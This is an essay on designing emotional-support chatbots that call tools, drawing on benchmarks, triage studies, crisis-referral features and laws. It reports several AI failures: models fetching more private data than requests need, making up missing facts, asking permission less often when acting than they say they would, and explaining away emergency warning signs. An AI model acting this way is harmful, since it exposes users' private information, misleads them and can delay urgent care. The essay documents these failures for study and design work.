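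The results fit this explanation. The four models whose hallucination rates fell most (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-235B, Qwen-plus and Qwen3-32B) also gained most in quality, in the same order. More accurate information may also have improved the conversations directly. Separating the two effects would require a simulated user who doesn't know which claims are unsupported, and Sui and colleagues didn't try one.

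There is a reasonable argument for making the simulated user suspicious. If a chatbot invents the Thursday appointment, the woman may feel better, go to sleep and discover the mistake only when she arrives at the practice. The simulated user's doubt brings that harm into the conversation, where the judge can see it. But it also makes the quality score a poor measure of how comforted a person would feel that night.

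Under the same design, a chatbot that checks a person's location before telling them about a quiet park two streets away is making a supported claim. The detector doesn't flag the claim, so the simulated user isn't prompted to wonder how the chatbot knew. A real person who had never mentioned where they were might find this unsettling.

The difference between the user types also comes partly from the test's design. Action-oriented users have instructions to welcome practical suggestions, and the effectiveness score rewards suggestions that users accept, so tools unsurprisingly helped most with them. The drop with emotion-oriented users is more informative for a designer, because it shows that some models could not adapt even when the user's messages were full of feeling. Real people also don't stay one type. The woman might want to talk at half past one and want an appointment ten minutes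 later.

No real user took part in the experiment, and simulated users are often easier to please. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users gave more information at the start, objected less when something went wrong and often rated the result more favourably. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that an agent's success rate could change by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user. Both studies tested customer-service tasks, and people's reactions to being comforted are probably even harder to imitate.

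Sui and colleagues asked people to score 150 of the finished conversations. Their overall scores agreed fairly well with the judge model's (a rank correlation of 0.74), but their information scores agreed less well (0.41). The raters used the same scoring instructions as the model, so the agreement shows that the model applied the criteria much as people would, but not whether the criteria describe good support.

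### The habit of advising people to do more

The information score is the weakest of those criteria. A conversation with no suggestions gets 1 point out of 4, however comforting it was. One with fewer than five suggestions, all very effective, can get 3, and a conversation needs many suggestions to get 4. A chatbot that helped the woman talk about her father's stroke and then suggested only a nurse's check would score lower than one that also suggested a walk, a playlist, a breathing exercise and a forum.

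In *People overlook subtractive solutions to mental health problems*, Barry and Adelina (2025) found that people tend to give more additive advice, which tells someone to start something or do more of it, than subtractive advice, which tells them to stop or do less. In the first of their eight studies, 240 Americans read about people with symptoms of depression or anxiety and wrote down what they would advise. They gave an average of 2.8 additive suggestions per case and 0.9 subtractive ones.

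The imbalance was even larger in 121 real replies from two Reddit forums about anxiety and depression, which averaged 1.9 additive suggestions and 0.2 subtractive ones. Participants in later experiments still gave more additive advice, even after they had learned the difference between the two kinds and been given five boxes for subtractive advice before the boxes for additive advice.

Two exceptions are useful for designing a chatbot. When a person's mental health was harmed only by things they did, such as gambling, participants suggested about as many things to stop as to start. They did the same when advising a close friend, and ranked the suggestions to stop something as more beneficial. Knowing how somebody spends their day may make it easier to see what they could drop, although participants who advised themselves still suggested slightly more things to start than to stop.

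GPT-4o favoured additive advice in every version of the task, and gave more of it than any human participant. In *Influence of solution efficiency and valence of instruction*, Uhler, Jordan and colleagues (2026) found the same tendency in tasks unrelated to mental health. They asked people, GPT-4 and GPT-4o to make patterns symmetrical and edit summaries, and both models added things more often than people did. Newer models may behave differently.

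Barry and Adelina didn't test which kind of advice helps more, and additive advice may often be better. The woman, for example, does need to add a blood-pressure check to her week. But someone who is already overwhelmed can see five good ideas as five more things they have failed to do. In the University of Bath's *Why mental health advice often adds to your to-do list* (2025), Adelina proposes building in prompts to explore what people could remove from their lives.

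Tools like those in TEA-Bench could strengthen the habit, because almost everything they find is something to add, such as a place to go, a song to play or a thread to read. A chatbot designed only to get a high information score would have little reason to ask what the person could stop doing. A more helpful chatbot might ask the woman what she has been doing since she gave up on sleep. If she has spent two hours reading about strokes, saying "You could leave the reading for tonight" may help more than finding another article, and it needs no tool.

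### Call the tool, hold back or ask first

Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, suggest judging a tool call by whether the model needs help, how much the tool would improve the answer, and whether the improvement is worth the cost. They measure the improvement as

Δ = s(with tool) − s(without tool)

where s is the quality of the answer. Without costs, a call is worth making when Δ is above zero. In one of their tests, the model GPT-OSS-120B described 500 people, places and things. Where its answer without a web search was poor or middling, searching improved 44% of the answers. Where the answer was already good, searching made 32% worse.

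The problem remains with a stronger model. GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 on the same task without searching and 0.86 when it had to search for every question. With hindsight about which searches would help, it could have scored 0.94 while searching for only 39% of the questions. When it decided for itself whether to search, it scored 0.85, so it gained almost nothing from having the choice.

In emotional support, the cost of a call includes more than time and money, since a look-up may expose private information. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *OverAct*, describe the decision as a threshold. Let θ be the probability that the person's request requires the tool, c₋ the cost of leaving out a necessary call, and c₊ the cost of making an unnecessary one. The model should call the tool when

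θ > c₊ / (c₋ + c₊)

Suppose failing to check the practice's opening hours would be four times as bad as checking them needlessly. The threshold is then 1/5, so the chatbot should look them up even if there is only a 25% chance that the woman needs them. If reading her medical record needlessly would be four times as bad as failing to read it, the threshold is 4/5. The instructions in TEA-Bench compare using tools to checking a phone to help a friend, which makes unnecessary tool use seem almost harmless and the threshold almost zero.

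Zhang and colleagues tested seven models on requests in areas such as banking and health care, and all of them retrieved more than the request required. Someone who asks for the date of their next appointment, for example, doesn't need the chatbot to fetch their medication list and test results. Precise requests caused almost no excess, but with vague ones the models called 2.7 times as many tools as necessary. People in distress often write vaguely, and the woman's first message contains no request at all. The researchers reduced the excess exposure of private data by 43% by making the model justify each planned call from the person's words and drop any it couldn't.

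Asking first avoids some of these mistakes, but the chatbot needs to know whether it is asking for permission ("May I check your calendar?") or for a missing fact ("Which practice are you with?"), a distinction Pochampally makes. Models often don't ask for missing facts. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites earlier research in which they tended to make them up instead.

Models also ask permission less often than they judge they should. Pochampally showed ten models a proposed action and asked what they would do, then had them carry out the same tasks with simulated tools. All ten stopped to ask less often when acting, and one model's rate fell from 47.5% of cases to 4.2%. But when three of the models had explicit written rules to apply, they made the correct decision at least 97% of the time. Designers should therefore write down when the chatbot must ask, because a general instruction to be considerate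 leaves too much to the model's judgement.

Too many questions are also a nuisance. In *ProAgent* (2025), twenty people tried an assistant that offers help unprompted and compared it with simpler versions. They found the simpler versions less useful, partly because those kept asking whether users needed help instead of giving it.

A sensible starting point is to draft the reply without a tool. If it is complete, there is nothing to look up. If it has a gap that only outside information can fill, the chatbot can consider what the look-up would reveal about the person and whether they would expect it. For the woman, the rules might work like this:

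| What she writes | What the chatbot does | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "What time does the practice open?" | Looks it up, if it knows which practice | She asked, the answer is public and a guess could be wrong |
| "Can you find me a time this week?" | Asks which practice if it doesn't know, then searches | The request covers the search, but not a booking |
| "I keep thinking about my dad" | Holds back and responds to that | No search result would improve the reply |
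| "Is 168 definitely not a stroke?", for the fifth time | Holds back | Another search would feed the reassurance-seeking |
| "I don't know how I'd fit it in" | Asks whether to check her calendar | The calendar would help, but it shows much more than free time |
| "My face feels numb on one side" | Tells her to call an ambulance | A search would cost time |

A designer could change several of these. If the woman is using her practice's own app, a search for free appointments tells the practice little it doesn't already know, so the chatbot could reasonably run it before she asks. It should wait for a suitable moment to mention the result. A general assistant that would have to search her emails for the name of her practice should ask her first.

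Even useful help can come at the wrong time. In *Oops, Not Now* (2026), ten people played a game with an AI helper, and four complained that it interrupted them, though they rarely objected to what it said. One disliked getting the answer before asking for it, and another got feedback after every change, even unfinished ones. Earlier research cited in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) found that people also differ in how much initiative they welcome, so the chatbot should adjust if someone keeps accepting or ignoring its offers.

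A tool call may have been intrusive if the person asks "How do you know where I am?", answers a suggestion by repeating the feeling they had just described, or starts writing much shorter messages. Another sign is that the chatbot keeps returning to the same personal detail, such as bringing up a woman's father in every reply when she has mentioned him only once. *OP-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbots with long-term memory, counts this repetition as a form of over-personalisation.

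Other signs appear only in the record of tool calls, which the person never sees. A designer can check this record for private information the chatbot fetched but never used, calls at almost every turn, and searches that began right after someone said they just wanted to talk. When the person notices a call they didn't expect, the chatbot should tell them what it looked up and offer to stop: "I used your phone's location to look for a clinic near you. I should have asked first, and I won't use it again unless you want me to."

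## Choosing the tool and writing its result into the reply

If the chatbot decides to look something up for the woman with the high reading, it still has to pick a tool that suits her and turn the result into a reply she can take in at half past one in the morning. ComPASS, the test by Huang and colleagues, covers both steps.

### Twelve tools and a hundred invented users

Huang and colleagues modelled their tools on everyday applications. The table groups the tools by the main kind of support that the five psychology researchers assigned to each.

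| Main kind of support | Tools |
|---|---|
| Emotional | Stickers; a "strength card" that names a character strength the person has shown |
| Informational | Web pages about psychology; film recommendations; inspirational stories |
| Practical | A solution writer; a schedule manager; a shopping assistant; a medical appointment service |
| Companionship | Role-playing a character; music; jokes |

Seven of the tools search stored collections, such as a public set of jokes, and three use a language model to write something new. The other two are the schedule manager and the appointment service. When a user needs a new medical appointment, a language model makes up the details, so ComPASS can't show how a chatbot responds when a real practice has no free slots.

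The 100 test users are also invented. A language model wrote each user a profile with their age, job, personality, health and family, and the tools they would like or dislike for each topic. It then wrote 15 situations per user, spread over several months, each with one message to the chatbot, for a total of 1,500 messages. The researchers checked all of this by hand and corrected the data of 43 users.

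In the main test, the chatbot receives one message and the user's full profile, makes a tool call and writes one reply. Another model, Kimi-K2.5, scores the reply from 1 to 5 on empathy, helpfulness, preference alignment, informativeness, fluency and safety.

Nearly every model produced a valid tool call more than 99% of the time, and the lowest rate was 95.9%. The scores therefore mostly reflect which tool a model chose and what it wrote afterwards.

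### Tools compared with empathy alone

Huang and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 answer the same messages empathetically, without tools. The table compares those replies with some of those written with tools. ComPASS-Qwen is a small model, Qwen3-8B, that the researchers trained for this task.

| Model | Empathy | Helpfulness | Preference alignment | Informativeness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
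| GPT-5.1 with tools | 4.15 | 3.80 | 3.39 | 3.54 | 4.08 |
| GPT-5.1, empathy only | 4.15 | 3.46 | 2.19 | 2.99 | 4.17 |
| ComPASS-Qwen with tools | 4.13 | 3.50 | 2.66 | 3.19 | 4.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with tools | 3.96 | 3.15 | 2.99 | 3.01 | 3.96 |
| Qwen3-8B with tools | 2.69 | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.18 | 3.02 |

With tools, GPT-5.1 was equally empathetic, more helpful and informative, and slightly less fluent. Huang and colleagues attribute the lower fluency to the mixed material that tools bring into a reply.

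The largest gap, in preference alignment, is the least meaningful. That score measures whether the chatbot used tools that the user likes in this kind of situation, so a reply that uses no tool is unlikely to score well, however well it suits the person. The informativeness score has a milder version of the same problem, because its scoring guide gives credit for picking out the most useful parts of a tool's result.

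The guide for helpfulness doesn't mention tools, so the fairest measure of what they added is the rise from 3.46 to 3.80, about a third of a point. Some of that gain may have come from the instructions instead, because GPT-5.1 with tools was told to support the user broadly, while the version without them was told to write an empathetic reply. Huang and colleagues didn't test a version that had no tools but was told to help in any way it could. Such a chatbot might have explained to the woman why one reading proves little, or suggested what she could say when she rings the practice.

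Tools also didn't make up for a weaker model. On helpfulness, every other model with tools scored below GPT-5.1 without them, except ComPASS-Qwen, which was ahead by 0.04. On empathy, all of them, including ComPASS-Qwen, scored below it. These models are no longer current, but a designer with a limited budget should probably still spend it on a model that writes well before adding a dozen tools.

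These scores are only as reliable as Kimi-K2.5, the model that assigned them. Three people scored 100 of the replies using the same guide, and their average scores had a correlation of 0.66 with the model's. The correlation was higher for empathy, helpfulness, informativeness and fluency (0.6 to 0.8) than for preference alignment and safety (0.4 to 0.6). But all 100 replies came from tool-using chatbots, so nobody checked the scores of the empathy-only replies. The sample also mixed replies from GPT-5.1 and the much weaker Qwen3-8B. People and a judge model can easily agree on which of those two is better and still disagree about a difference of a third of a point.

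A judge can also miss problems that appear only when the person answers. *CompanionBench* (Liu, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a test of 28 AI companions, gives the example of a woman who is getting married next year and is terrified of marriage. The warmest-sounding of three sample replies calls her fear normal, predicts that the couple will be very happy and suggests talking to her fiancé. She answers "mm." and stops opening up, because people keep telling her that marriage is fine. A less cosy reply that recognises her fear of losing her say over her own life gets her to explain. The woman is simulated and the replies are illustrations, but in ComPASS the exchange would have ended before she answered.

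Longer conversations with simulated users wouldn't entirely solve this, because Heo, Jin and Jo, in *Stress-Testing Emotional Support Models*, find that simulated help-seekers are often too cooperative as well.

### The man or woman with the check-up

As an example, Huang and colleagues compare two replies to a user who is preparing for a medical check-up and wants to keep everything organised. GPT-5.1, without tools, acknowledges the effort and sense of responsibility this takes, and mostly encourages the user. ComPASS-Qwen looks up the appointment, gives its details, reassures the user that the arrangement is in place and offers to help with further preparation. The two replies scored about the same for empathy, fluency and safety, and ComPASS-Qwen's scored higher on the other three measures.

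ComPASS-Qwen's reply is better for a user who is afraid they got the date wrong, because it gives them a reason to worry less. It also suits the request to keep things organised. GPT-5.1's praise would mean more to someone who is proud of finally dealing with their health and wants somebody to notice.

Neither reply helps the user much with preparing for the appointment. The user has presumably known about it for some time, and may be wondering whether to eat beforehand, which medicines to list or what to ask the doctor. ComPASS-Qwen offers to help with this later. GPT-5.1 could have helped straight away, without a tool, by suggesting that the user write down their medicines and ask the clinic about eating. Its instructions to show empathy may have made that less likely.

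The example is also favourable, since the researchers chose it and the user's profile lists the appointment service as a preferred tool. If the service had found no appointment, the reassurance would have been false, and a good reply would have had to give the user that news without causing panic.

### Choosing well or writing well

To find out which step matters more, Huang and colleagues split the work between a strong model and a weak one.

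| Model that calls the tool | Model that writes the reply | Empathy | Helpfulness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.1 | 4.15 | 3.80 | 3.54 |
| Qwen3-8B | GPT-5.1 | 4.09 | 3.58 | 3.34 |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen3-8B | 2.84 | 2.59 | 2.50 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 2.69 | 2.18 | 2.18 |

Giving the tool call to the weak model lowered helpfulness by 0.22, while giving it the writing lowered helpfulness by 1.21. Huang and colleagues conclude that a designer who can use a large model for only one step should use it for the writing.

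ComPASS-Qwen is Qwen3-8B trained on 22,276 filtered samples of tool calls and replies that GPT-5.1 wrote for 400 invented users. Training raised its helpfulness score from 2.18 to 3.50 and its empathy score from 2.69 to 4.13, but its preference alignment score only from 2.50 to 2.66. The model seems to have learned to write like GPT-5.1 much better than it learned to suit a particular user. The test users were invented by the same process as the training users, so it may do less well with real people.

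Saving money on the tool call is probably good advice only when a poor choice does little damage. If a model recommends a film where a song would have been better, a good writer can still turn the recommendation into a pleasant reply. But if it searches the wrong practice's calendar, good writing can't correct the mistake and makes the user more likely to believe it.

Some tool calls are also much harder than those in ComPASS. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (Singh, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on tasks in ten areas, including telehealth and banking, that need 6.5 tool calls on average. The simulated users had feelings such as anger, fear or sadness, and could end the conversation if the chatbot kept asking unnecessary questions. The best model completed 78.6% of the tasks on average, but succeeded in all three attempts on only 66.5%. With a different model playing the users, the best results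 were 55.9% and 32.2%. A chatbot that has to find the woman's practice, search for the right type of appointment and move a conflicting event in her calendar faces a task more like these than like choosing a sticker.

Jokes were the riskiest choice in ComPASS. When models told them, the sum of the six scores differed by more than 10 points out of 30 between the best and worst models. Strength cards and role-play scored fairly well whichever model used them. The woman might enjoy a joke about blood pressure on another day, but the chatbot has no good way of knowing whether she would tonight, so it shouldn't joke unless she does first.

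### Using what the person said before

In the main test, the chatbot gets a profile listing the tools the user likes. Real users rarely provide such a list, so Huang and colleagues ran a second test in which the chatbot knew only basic facts such as age and occupation. It could also see the user's earlier exchanges and whether the user had liked each reply. Another model supplied these likes and dislikes. After 12 exchanges, the judge scored the last three replies on how well they matched the user's preferences.

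| Model | Without history | With history |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.83 | 2.94 |
| Qwen3-Max | 2.46 | 2.65 |
| ComPASS-Qwen | 2.36 | 2.50 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.39 | 2.22 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.32 | 2.15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.93 | 1.75 |

History helped all the large models and hurt all the small ones, apart from ComPASS-Qwen, whose training had included such histories. Huang and colleagues think that small models struggle to infer unstated preferences. Even GPT-5.1 gained only modestly, and its score stayed well below the 3.39 it reached with the full profile. It may therefore be more useful for the chatbot to ask the woman once whether she would rather phone or book online, and store her answer, than to infer her preference from a dozen likes.

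A chatbot can't always reread a long history, so many systems search it for a few relevant memories. This is much like a tool call, except that it searches the person's own past. *ENPMR-Bench* (Fu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests this search on 1,872 short emotional-support conversations in Chinese, matching each kind of need with the memories that should help. For instance, a lonely person should benefit from a memory about a relationship, and someone who has lost confidence should benefit from a memory of a past success or a supportive friend.

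Standard search methods look for memories that resemble the person's message. The best of them put the intended memory among its first ten results only 46% of the time, and in first place less than 10% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 scored 4.91 out of 5 for empathy when given the intended memory, compared with at most 4.38 when given memories from these searches. Human raters also preferred replies based on the intended memory to those where the model had picked one itself, giving DeepSeek-V3 4.63 instead of 4.23 for empathy.

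The retrieved content made more difference here than in ComPASS, perhaps because a memory is harder to replace than a song. In one example, a photographer feels that nobody understands his environmental work after visitors at a charity event were cold about it. The model praises his talent when it has no help, but when given the intended memory, it reminds him of a professor who appreciates his work and suggests talking to him, which could lead to support from someone who knows him.

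The intended memory isn't always the best one to use. The researchers wrote each conversation around one memory and counted that memory as the right answer. When they told the model to reason step by step, it instead reminded the photographer of a little girl at his exhibition who had asked her mother whether they could use fewer plastic bags. That memory is also evidence that someone understood him, and it is arguably more touching. In the reply about the professor, the model promises that he would "definitely get how you're feeling", which it can't know.

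Fetching memories can also make support worse. In *LifeSide*, Wu, Deng and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini read either a simulated user's conversation history or only a few records retrieved by one of seven systems. The retrieved records made it 14 to 27% better at identifying the past causes of the user's distress, but lowered its empathy scores by 8 to 22% and its scores for helping the user reach a calmer state by 36 to 44%. The researchers suspect that searches return fragments and lose the order of events. For example, a search might find that the user's father had a stroke at 58 but miss her later message asking the chatbot not to keep bringing it up.

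### Results that should stay out of the reply

Some tools only help the chatbot understand the person. *TOOL-ED* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to use tool calls for empathy. Its tool was a model of everyday common sense. If someone writes that job interviews make them sweat, the model suggests that they want a job and feel nervous. The chatbot decides when to call the model and then writes an ordinary reply.

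To create training examples, a language model marked the points in existing conversations where the tool might help. A check then kept only the calls whose results were relevant to the human listener's actual reply. Chatbots trained with this check called the tool in 15 to 35% of cases, compared with 62 to 83% for those trained without it. The chatbots trained with the check also gave replies closer to the human ones on most measures, so the extra calls had probably added more irrelevant information than useful information.

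Three human raters also compared the tool-using version of one model, Qwen1.5-14B, with a version trained on the same conversations without the tool. They found the tool-using version more empathetic in 61% of 100 conversations and less empathetic in 6%. Both models are very old, and a current model may not need a separate tool to guess that an interview makes someone nervous.

The chatbot shouldn't present such a guess to the person as a finding. If a tool suggests that the woman feels ashamed, the chatbot can choose gentler words or ask her about it. Telling her "My analysis indicates that you are experiencing shame" would make her feel watched, and the analysis may be wrong.

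### One calendar result, written badly and well

An appointment, by contrast, has to appear in the reply, and whether the woman can use it depends on the wording. Suppose she writes, "Yes, the appointment, I suppose. I feel so stupid for leaving it." The chatbot searches her practice's calendar and finds four free times: the nurse on Thursday at 8:40 and at 15:10, a healthcare assistant on Friday at 11:30, and a doctor next Tuesday at 9:00. The result also contains room numbers, booking codes and the time the calendar was last updated, 18:30.

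In Huang and colleagues' scoring guides, a reply that correctly repeats what the tool returned gets a middling mark, and one that selects what this person needs gets a higher mark. Replies lose marks for listing facts when someone needs emotional support, and for being safe but cold.

| Reply | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|
| "Available: Thu 8:40, nurse, room 2; Thu 15:10, nurse, room 4; Fri 11:30, healthcare assistant, room 1; Tue 9:00, doctor, room 6." | It copies the result, leaves her to compare four options and ignores how she feels |
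| "High blood pressure is a major cause of stroke, so you shouldn't wait any longer. The nurse is free on Thursday at 8:40." | It uses her worst fear to hurry her and repeats the criticism she has just made of herself |
| "You're not stupid at all! You're all set for Thursday, and everything will be fine." | Nobody has booked anything, and the chatbot can't know what the nurse will find |
| "As your father had a stroke at 58 and you've been awake for hours, I searched your practice's calendar and found Thursday at 8:40." | It recites personal details that she doesn't need in order to choose a time |
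| "There might be something on Thursday if you're interested." | It is too vague to act on and doesn't tell her where the information came from |

A better reply would be:

"You're not stupid. Plenty of people put this off because they're frightened. Your practice's online calendar shows the nurse free on Thursday at 8:40. Would that suit you, or would the afternoon be easier?"

The reply first answers her remark about being stupid, because that part of her message hurts. Then it gives her one time and its source. The closing question lets her know about the afternoon without another list, and she can answer it in a word. The reply leaves out the room number, which she won't need until she has an appointment, and the doctor's slot, which she'll need only if she can't make the earlier ones.

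The order should depend on her message. If she had only asked "When is the nurse free?", the time should come first so that she doesn't have to read past the sympathy to find it. Feng found that advice works best after comfort and questions, but that finding concerned advice friends gave about a problem, and giving someone a time she has just asked for is simpler.

There is no proven best length for a reply. The emotional-support instructions in *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026) call for two to four sentences, while TEA-Bench limits replies to fewer than 30 words. Researchers chose both limits for tests. Four short sentences are enough for an appointment, but an explanation of her reading, with warning signs, needs more. To shorten a reply, the chatbot should cut its account of how it searched before the source or the time.

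The age of the result matters only if it affects what she does. If she wants to wait until morning to decide, the chatbot should mention that the calendar last updated at half past six and that someone else may take the slot. Otherwise the detail gives her another worry.

The search could also come back empty. The chatbot might then write: "I can't see a free nurse appointment this week, I'm sorry. The practice may keep some back for people who ring, so it's still worth calling when it opens and telling them the reading was 168 over 95." This gives her the bad news and something to do about it. An error needs different wording, such as "The calendar isn't loading, so I don't know yet what's free." If the chatbot reports the error as an empty calendar, she may put off the check for another week even though the nurse was free on Thursday.

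## Booking, referring and alerting others on the person's behalf

Suppose the calendar loads after all, and the woman with the high reading agrees to a Thursday appointment. The appointments in ComPASS were simulated, so a model's booking mistakes harmed no one. Companies now run assistants that book real appointments, and a mistake can send her to a practice that isn't expecting her or reveal information about her health to someone who shouldn't have it.

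### What health assistants could do in late 2026

Amazon says its Health AI, an assistant for people in the United States, can answer questions, book appointments, request prescription renewals, and connect people by message, by video or in person with One Medical, a chain of clinics Amazon owns. It reads a person's medical records only after they consent. Amazon doesn't explain whether the assistant also checks the details with them before booking.

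Clinics can also have an AI agent answer the phone. Kayser (2026) reports in *Amazon is giving its patient-facing AI agents more to do* that Amazon Connect Health can now handle incoming calls by itself, even outside office hours, and complete several tasks in one call. If her practice had such a system, the woman could call at half past one in the morning and book an appointment. Pennic (2026) reports in *Zocdoc Launches Care Access Network to Make Providers Bookable* that Zocdoc, a US booking service, opened its network of doctors to Google's Gemini and Amazon Health AI. Zocdoc takes available appointment times directly from more than 175 record and practice-management systems, so the times should be up to date.

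ChatGPT's health feature mostly explains information rather than acting on a person's behalf. According to OpenAI's help page *Health in ChatGPT*, people in the US can connect their medical records and the health data on their phones, and ChatGPT can then explain a test result or prepare questions for an appointment. It can't change a clinic's records. If someone says they have stopped taking a medicine and asks for an update, ChatGPT corrects its own profile of them and shows a confirmation, but the doctor's list stays the same. A tired person could easily think the confirmation means the doctor knows. In November, Apple began testing a chatbot that answers health questions, according to ABC News' *Apple launches an AI health chatbot as part of a research study* (2026).

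The rules for when these assistants ask permission can change within months. In July, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), ChatGPT by default asked for permission before using connected records in a reply. OpenAI also promised not to train its models on conversations that used those records, whatever the person's settings. By late November the default had become "Allow low-risk actions", and OpenAI could train on such conversations unless the person had the relevant setting switched off. OpenAI still kept the records themselves out of training and advertising. Someone who connected their records in July because of the original promise may not have noticed the change.

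### Judging urgency before booking anything

An appointment on Thursday is only useful if the woman can safely wait until then. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested how well an early version of ChatGPT's health feature judged how urgently patients needed care. They wrote 30 medical scenarios, each with and without measurements such as blood tests, and varied each of the 60 resulting descriptions in 16 ways, for instance by changing the patient's race or adding a friend who played down the symptoms. Three doctors decided in advance whether each patient should stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department.

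When the doctors had agreed that a patient needed the emergency department, ChatGPT Health instead recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours in 33 of 64 responses (52%). It also recommended a doctor for 65% of the patients who could have stayed at home, and for almost all of them when the message contained no measurements.

The 52% comes from only two scenarios. Ramaswamy and colleagues also ran four textbook emergencies, and ChatGPT Health got all of those right.

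| Emergency | Responses that underrated it |
|---|---|
| Worsening asthma | 28 of 32 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood | 5 of 32 |
| Stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis, torn aorta | 0 of 128 |

If the woman had written that one side of her face was drooping, the chatbot would probably have sent her to hospital. The asthma replies are more worrying for anyone designing reassurance. ChatGPT Health often named the warning sign and then explained it away, for example by pointing out that the patient could still speak in full sentences. This cognitive reassurance reached the wrong conclusion, and a patient would have found it more convincing than "I'm sure everything will be fine".

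The test's format may have caused some of the errors. Ramaswamy and colleagues made ChatGPT Health pick one of four letters, even if it would normally ask a question first. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave six other models the standard version of the same asthma and ketoacidosis cases. The models underrated 17% of the cases in the original format, 50% when the cases were in a patient's own words and the models could answer freely, and 21% when the patient's words stayed the same but the models had to pick a letter.

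All the free answers that counted as errors recommended seeing a doctor the same day, which the scoring put in the "24 to 48 hours" category. Most of the free answers on these cases also told the patient which signs or readings meant they should go to the emergency department instead. Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health, so they can't rule out that it misses emergencies. But their results make 52% a poor estimate of how often a chatbot misses an emergency in ordinary use, where it can ask a question and the patient can answer.

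Newer models seem to do better, though not equally well. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a test on breathing problems, ChatGPT-5.5 underrated the risk in 4 of 50 high-risk cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. In OpenAI's own comparison, reported in *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), doctors found fewer missed warning signs in replies from GPT-5.5 Instant than in those from older models or other doctors.

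A chatbot that can book appointments has an extra reason to ask about symptoms first, because offering someone an appointment on Thursday implies that she can wait until then. It should also be careful if she adds that her husband thinks the symptoms are nothing. In borderline cases, ChatGPT Health's recommendation changed in 13% of responses with comments like that, compared with 3% without them. About half of all the changes in those cases were towards less urgent care, though most stayed within what the doctors considered acceptable.

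### Crisis lines, trusted contacts and the law

Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested seven scenarios in which someone was thinking about suicide. ChatGPT Health was supposed to show a banner with a link to the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, the US helpline. Each scenario was written with and without measurements, and the banner appeared for only four of the 14 versions. In one scenario, a 27-year-old man had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only his symptoms, but in none when it also included normal blood tests, which are irrelevant to whether he is in danger.

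In Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), one of the researchers describes the alerts as inverted relative to risk. The detailed results show a weaker pattern. The alert banner appeared in 16 of 96 responses (17%) when the person had a method in mind and in 25 of 128 (20%) when they did not, so it was nearly unrelated to this sign of danger. That is still a serious fault, but the count covers only the banner, and a reply without one could still urge the person to get help.

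*Large language models for late-life depression*, a later paper, found that ChatGPT gave a complete crisis response in only 12 of 30 cases, Gemini in 8 and Doubao, a Chinese chatbot, in 4.

Even when a referral appears, it can feel like a dismissal. Someone who has just admitted to suicidal thoughts may read "I can't help with this. Please call 988" as proof that they are too much trouble. A chatbot in the US might write instead:

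"I'm glad you told me. Do you think you might act on this tonight? If so, or if you aren't sure, please call or text 988 now, or call 911 if you're in immediate danger. You could start with 'I'm having thoughts of suicide and I don't want to be alone with them.' You can keep writing to me while you wait for someone to answer."

This refers the person just as clearly, but it gives them a first sentence to say and doesn't end the conversation.

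Some people may find it easier to hear from a friend than to call a stranger. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets an adult name another adult as a contact, who has a week to accept. If automated monitoring detects a possibly serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways for the user to get in touch with them first. Trained reviewers then aim to review the situation within an hour. If they agree that it is serious, the contact receives a short message that gives the general reason and asks them to check in, without including any of the conversation. ChatGPT also continues to suggest helplines. Either person can end the arrangement at any time.

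The user agrees in advance, but ChatGPT doesn't ask again before sending an alert, so one can go out against their wishes at the time. A good argument for this is that people can choose a contact while they are calm, knowing they might refuse help in a crisis. But the contact may since have become a cause of the crisis, such as a partner who has turned violent. Users who fear an alert may also stop mentioning suicidal thoughts. A chatbot could reduce the first risk by asking every few months whether the contact is still the right person. The second is harder to fix, because the reviewers can stop false alarms but don't see conversations that the automated system missed.

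California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, applies to companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Their operators must maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line. Operators must also make clear that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could think it was human, and at least every three hours they must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. From July 2027, they must report each year how many crisis referrals they made. People harmed by a violation can sue.

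New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, also requires crisis referrals, and makes operators remind all users every three hours that they aren't talking to a human. Neither law requires an operator to contact a relative or find out whether anyone rang the hotline, so a company could report its referrals to California without knowing whether they helped anyone. The Californian law also exempts bots used only for customer service. That probably includes an assistant that just books appointments for a doctor's practice, although patients may tell it the same things they would tell a companion bot.

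### When to ask first

Outside emergencies, a chatbot can compare the cost of a question with the damage it might prevent. Let p be the chance that an action is wrong for the person, h the harm if it is, and c the cost of asking, including the delay. Acting without asking has an expected harm of p × h. If the person's answer reliably prevents a mistake, the chatbot should ask when

c < p × h

The numbers below are invented, and count the cost of one question as 1.

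| Action | What the woman has written | p | h | p × h | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
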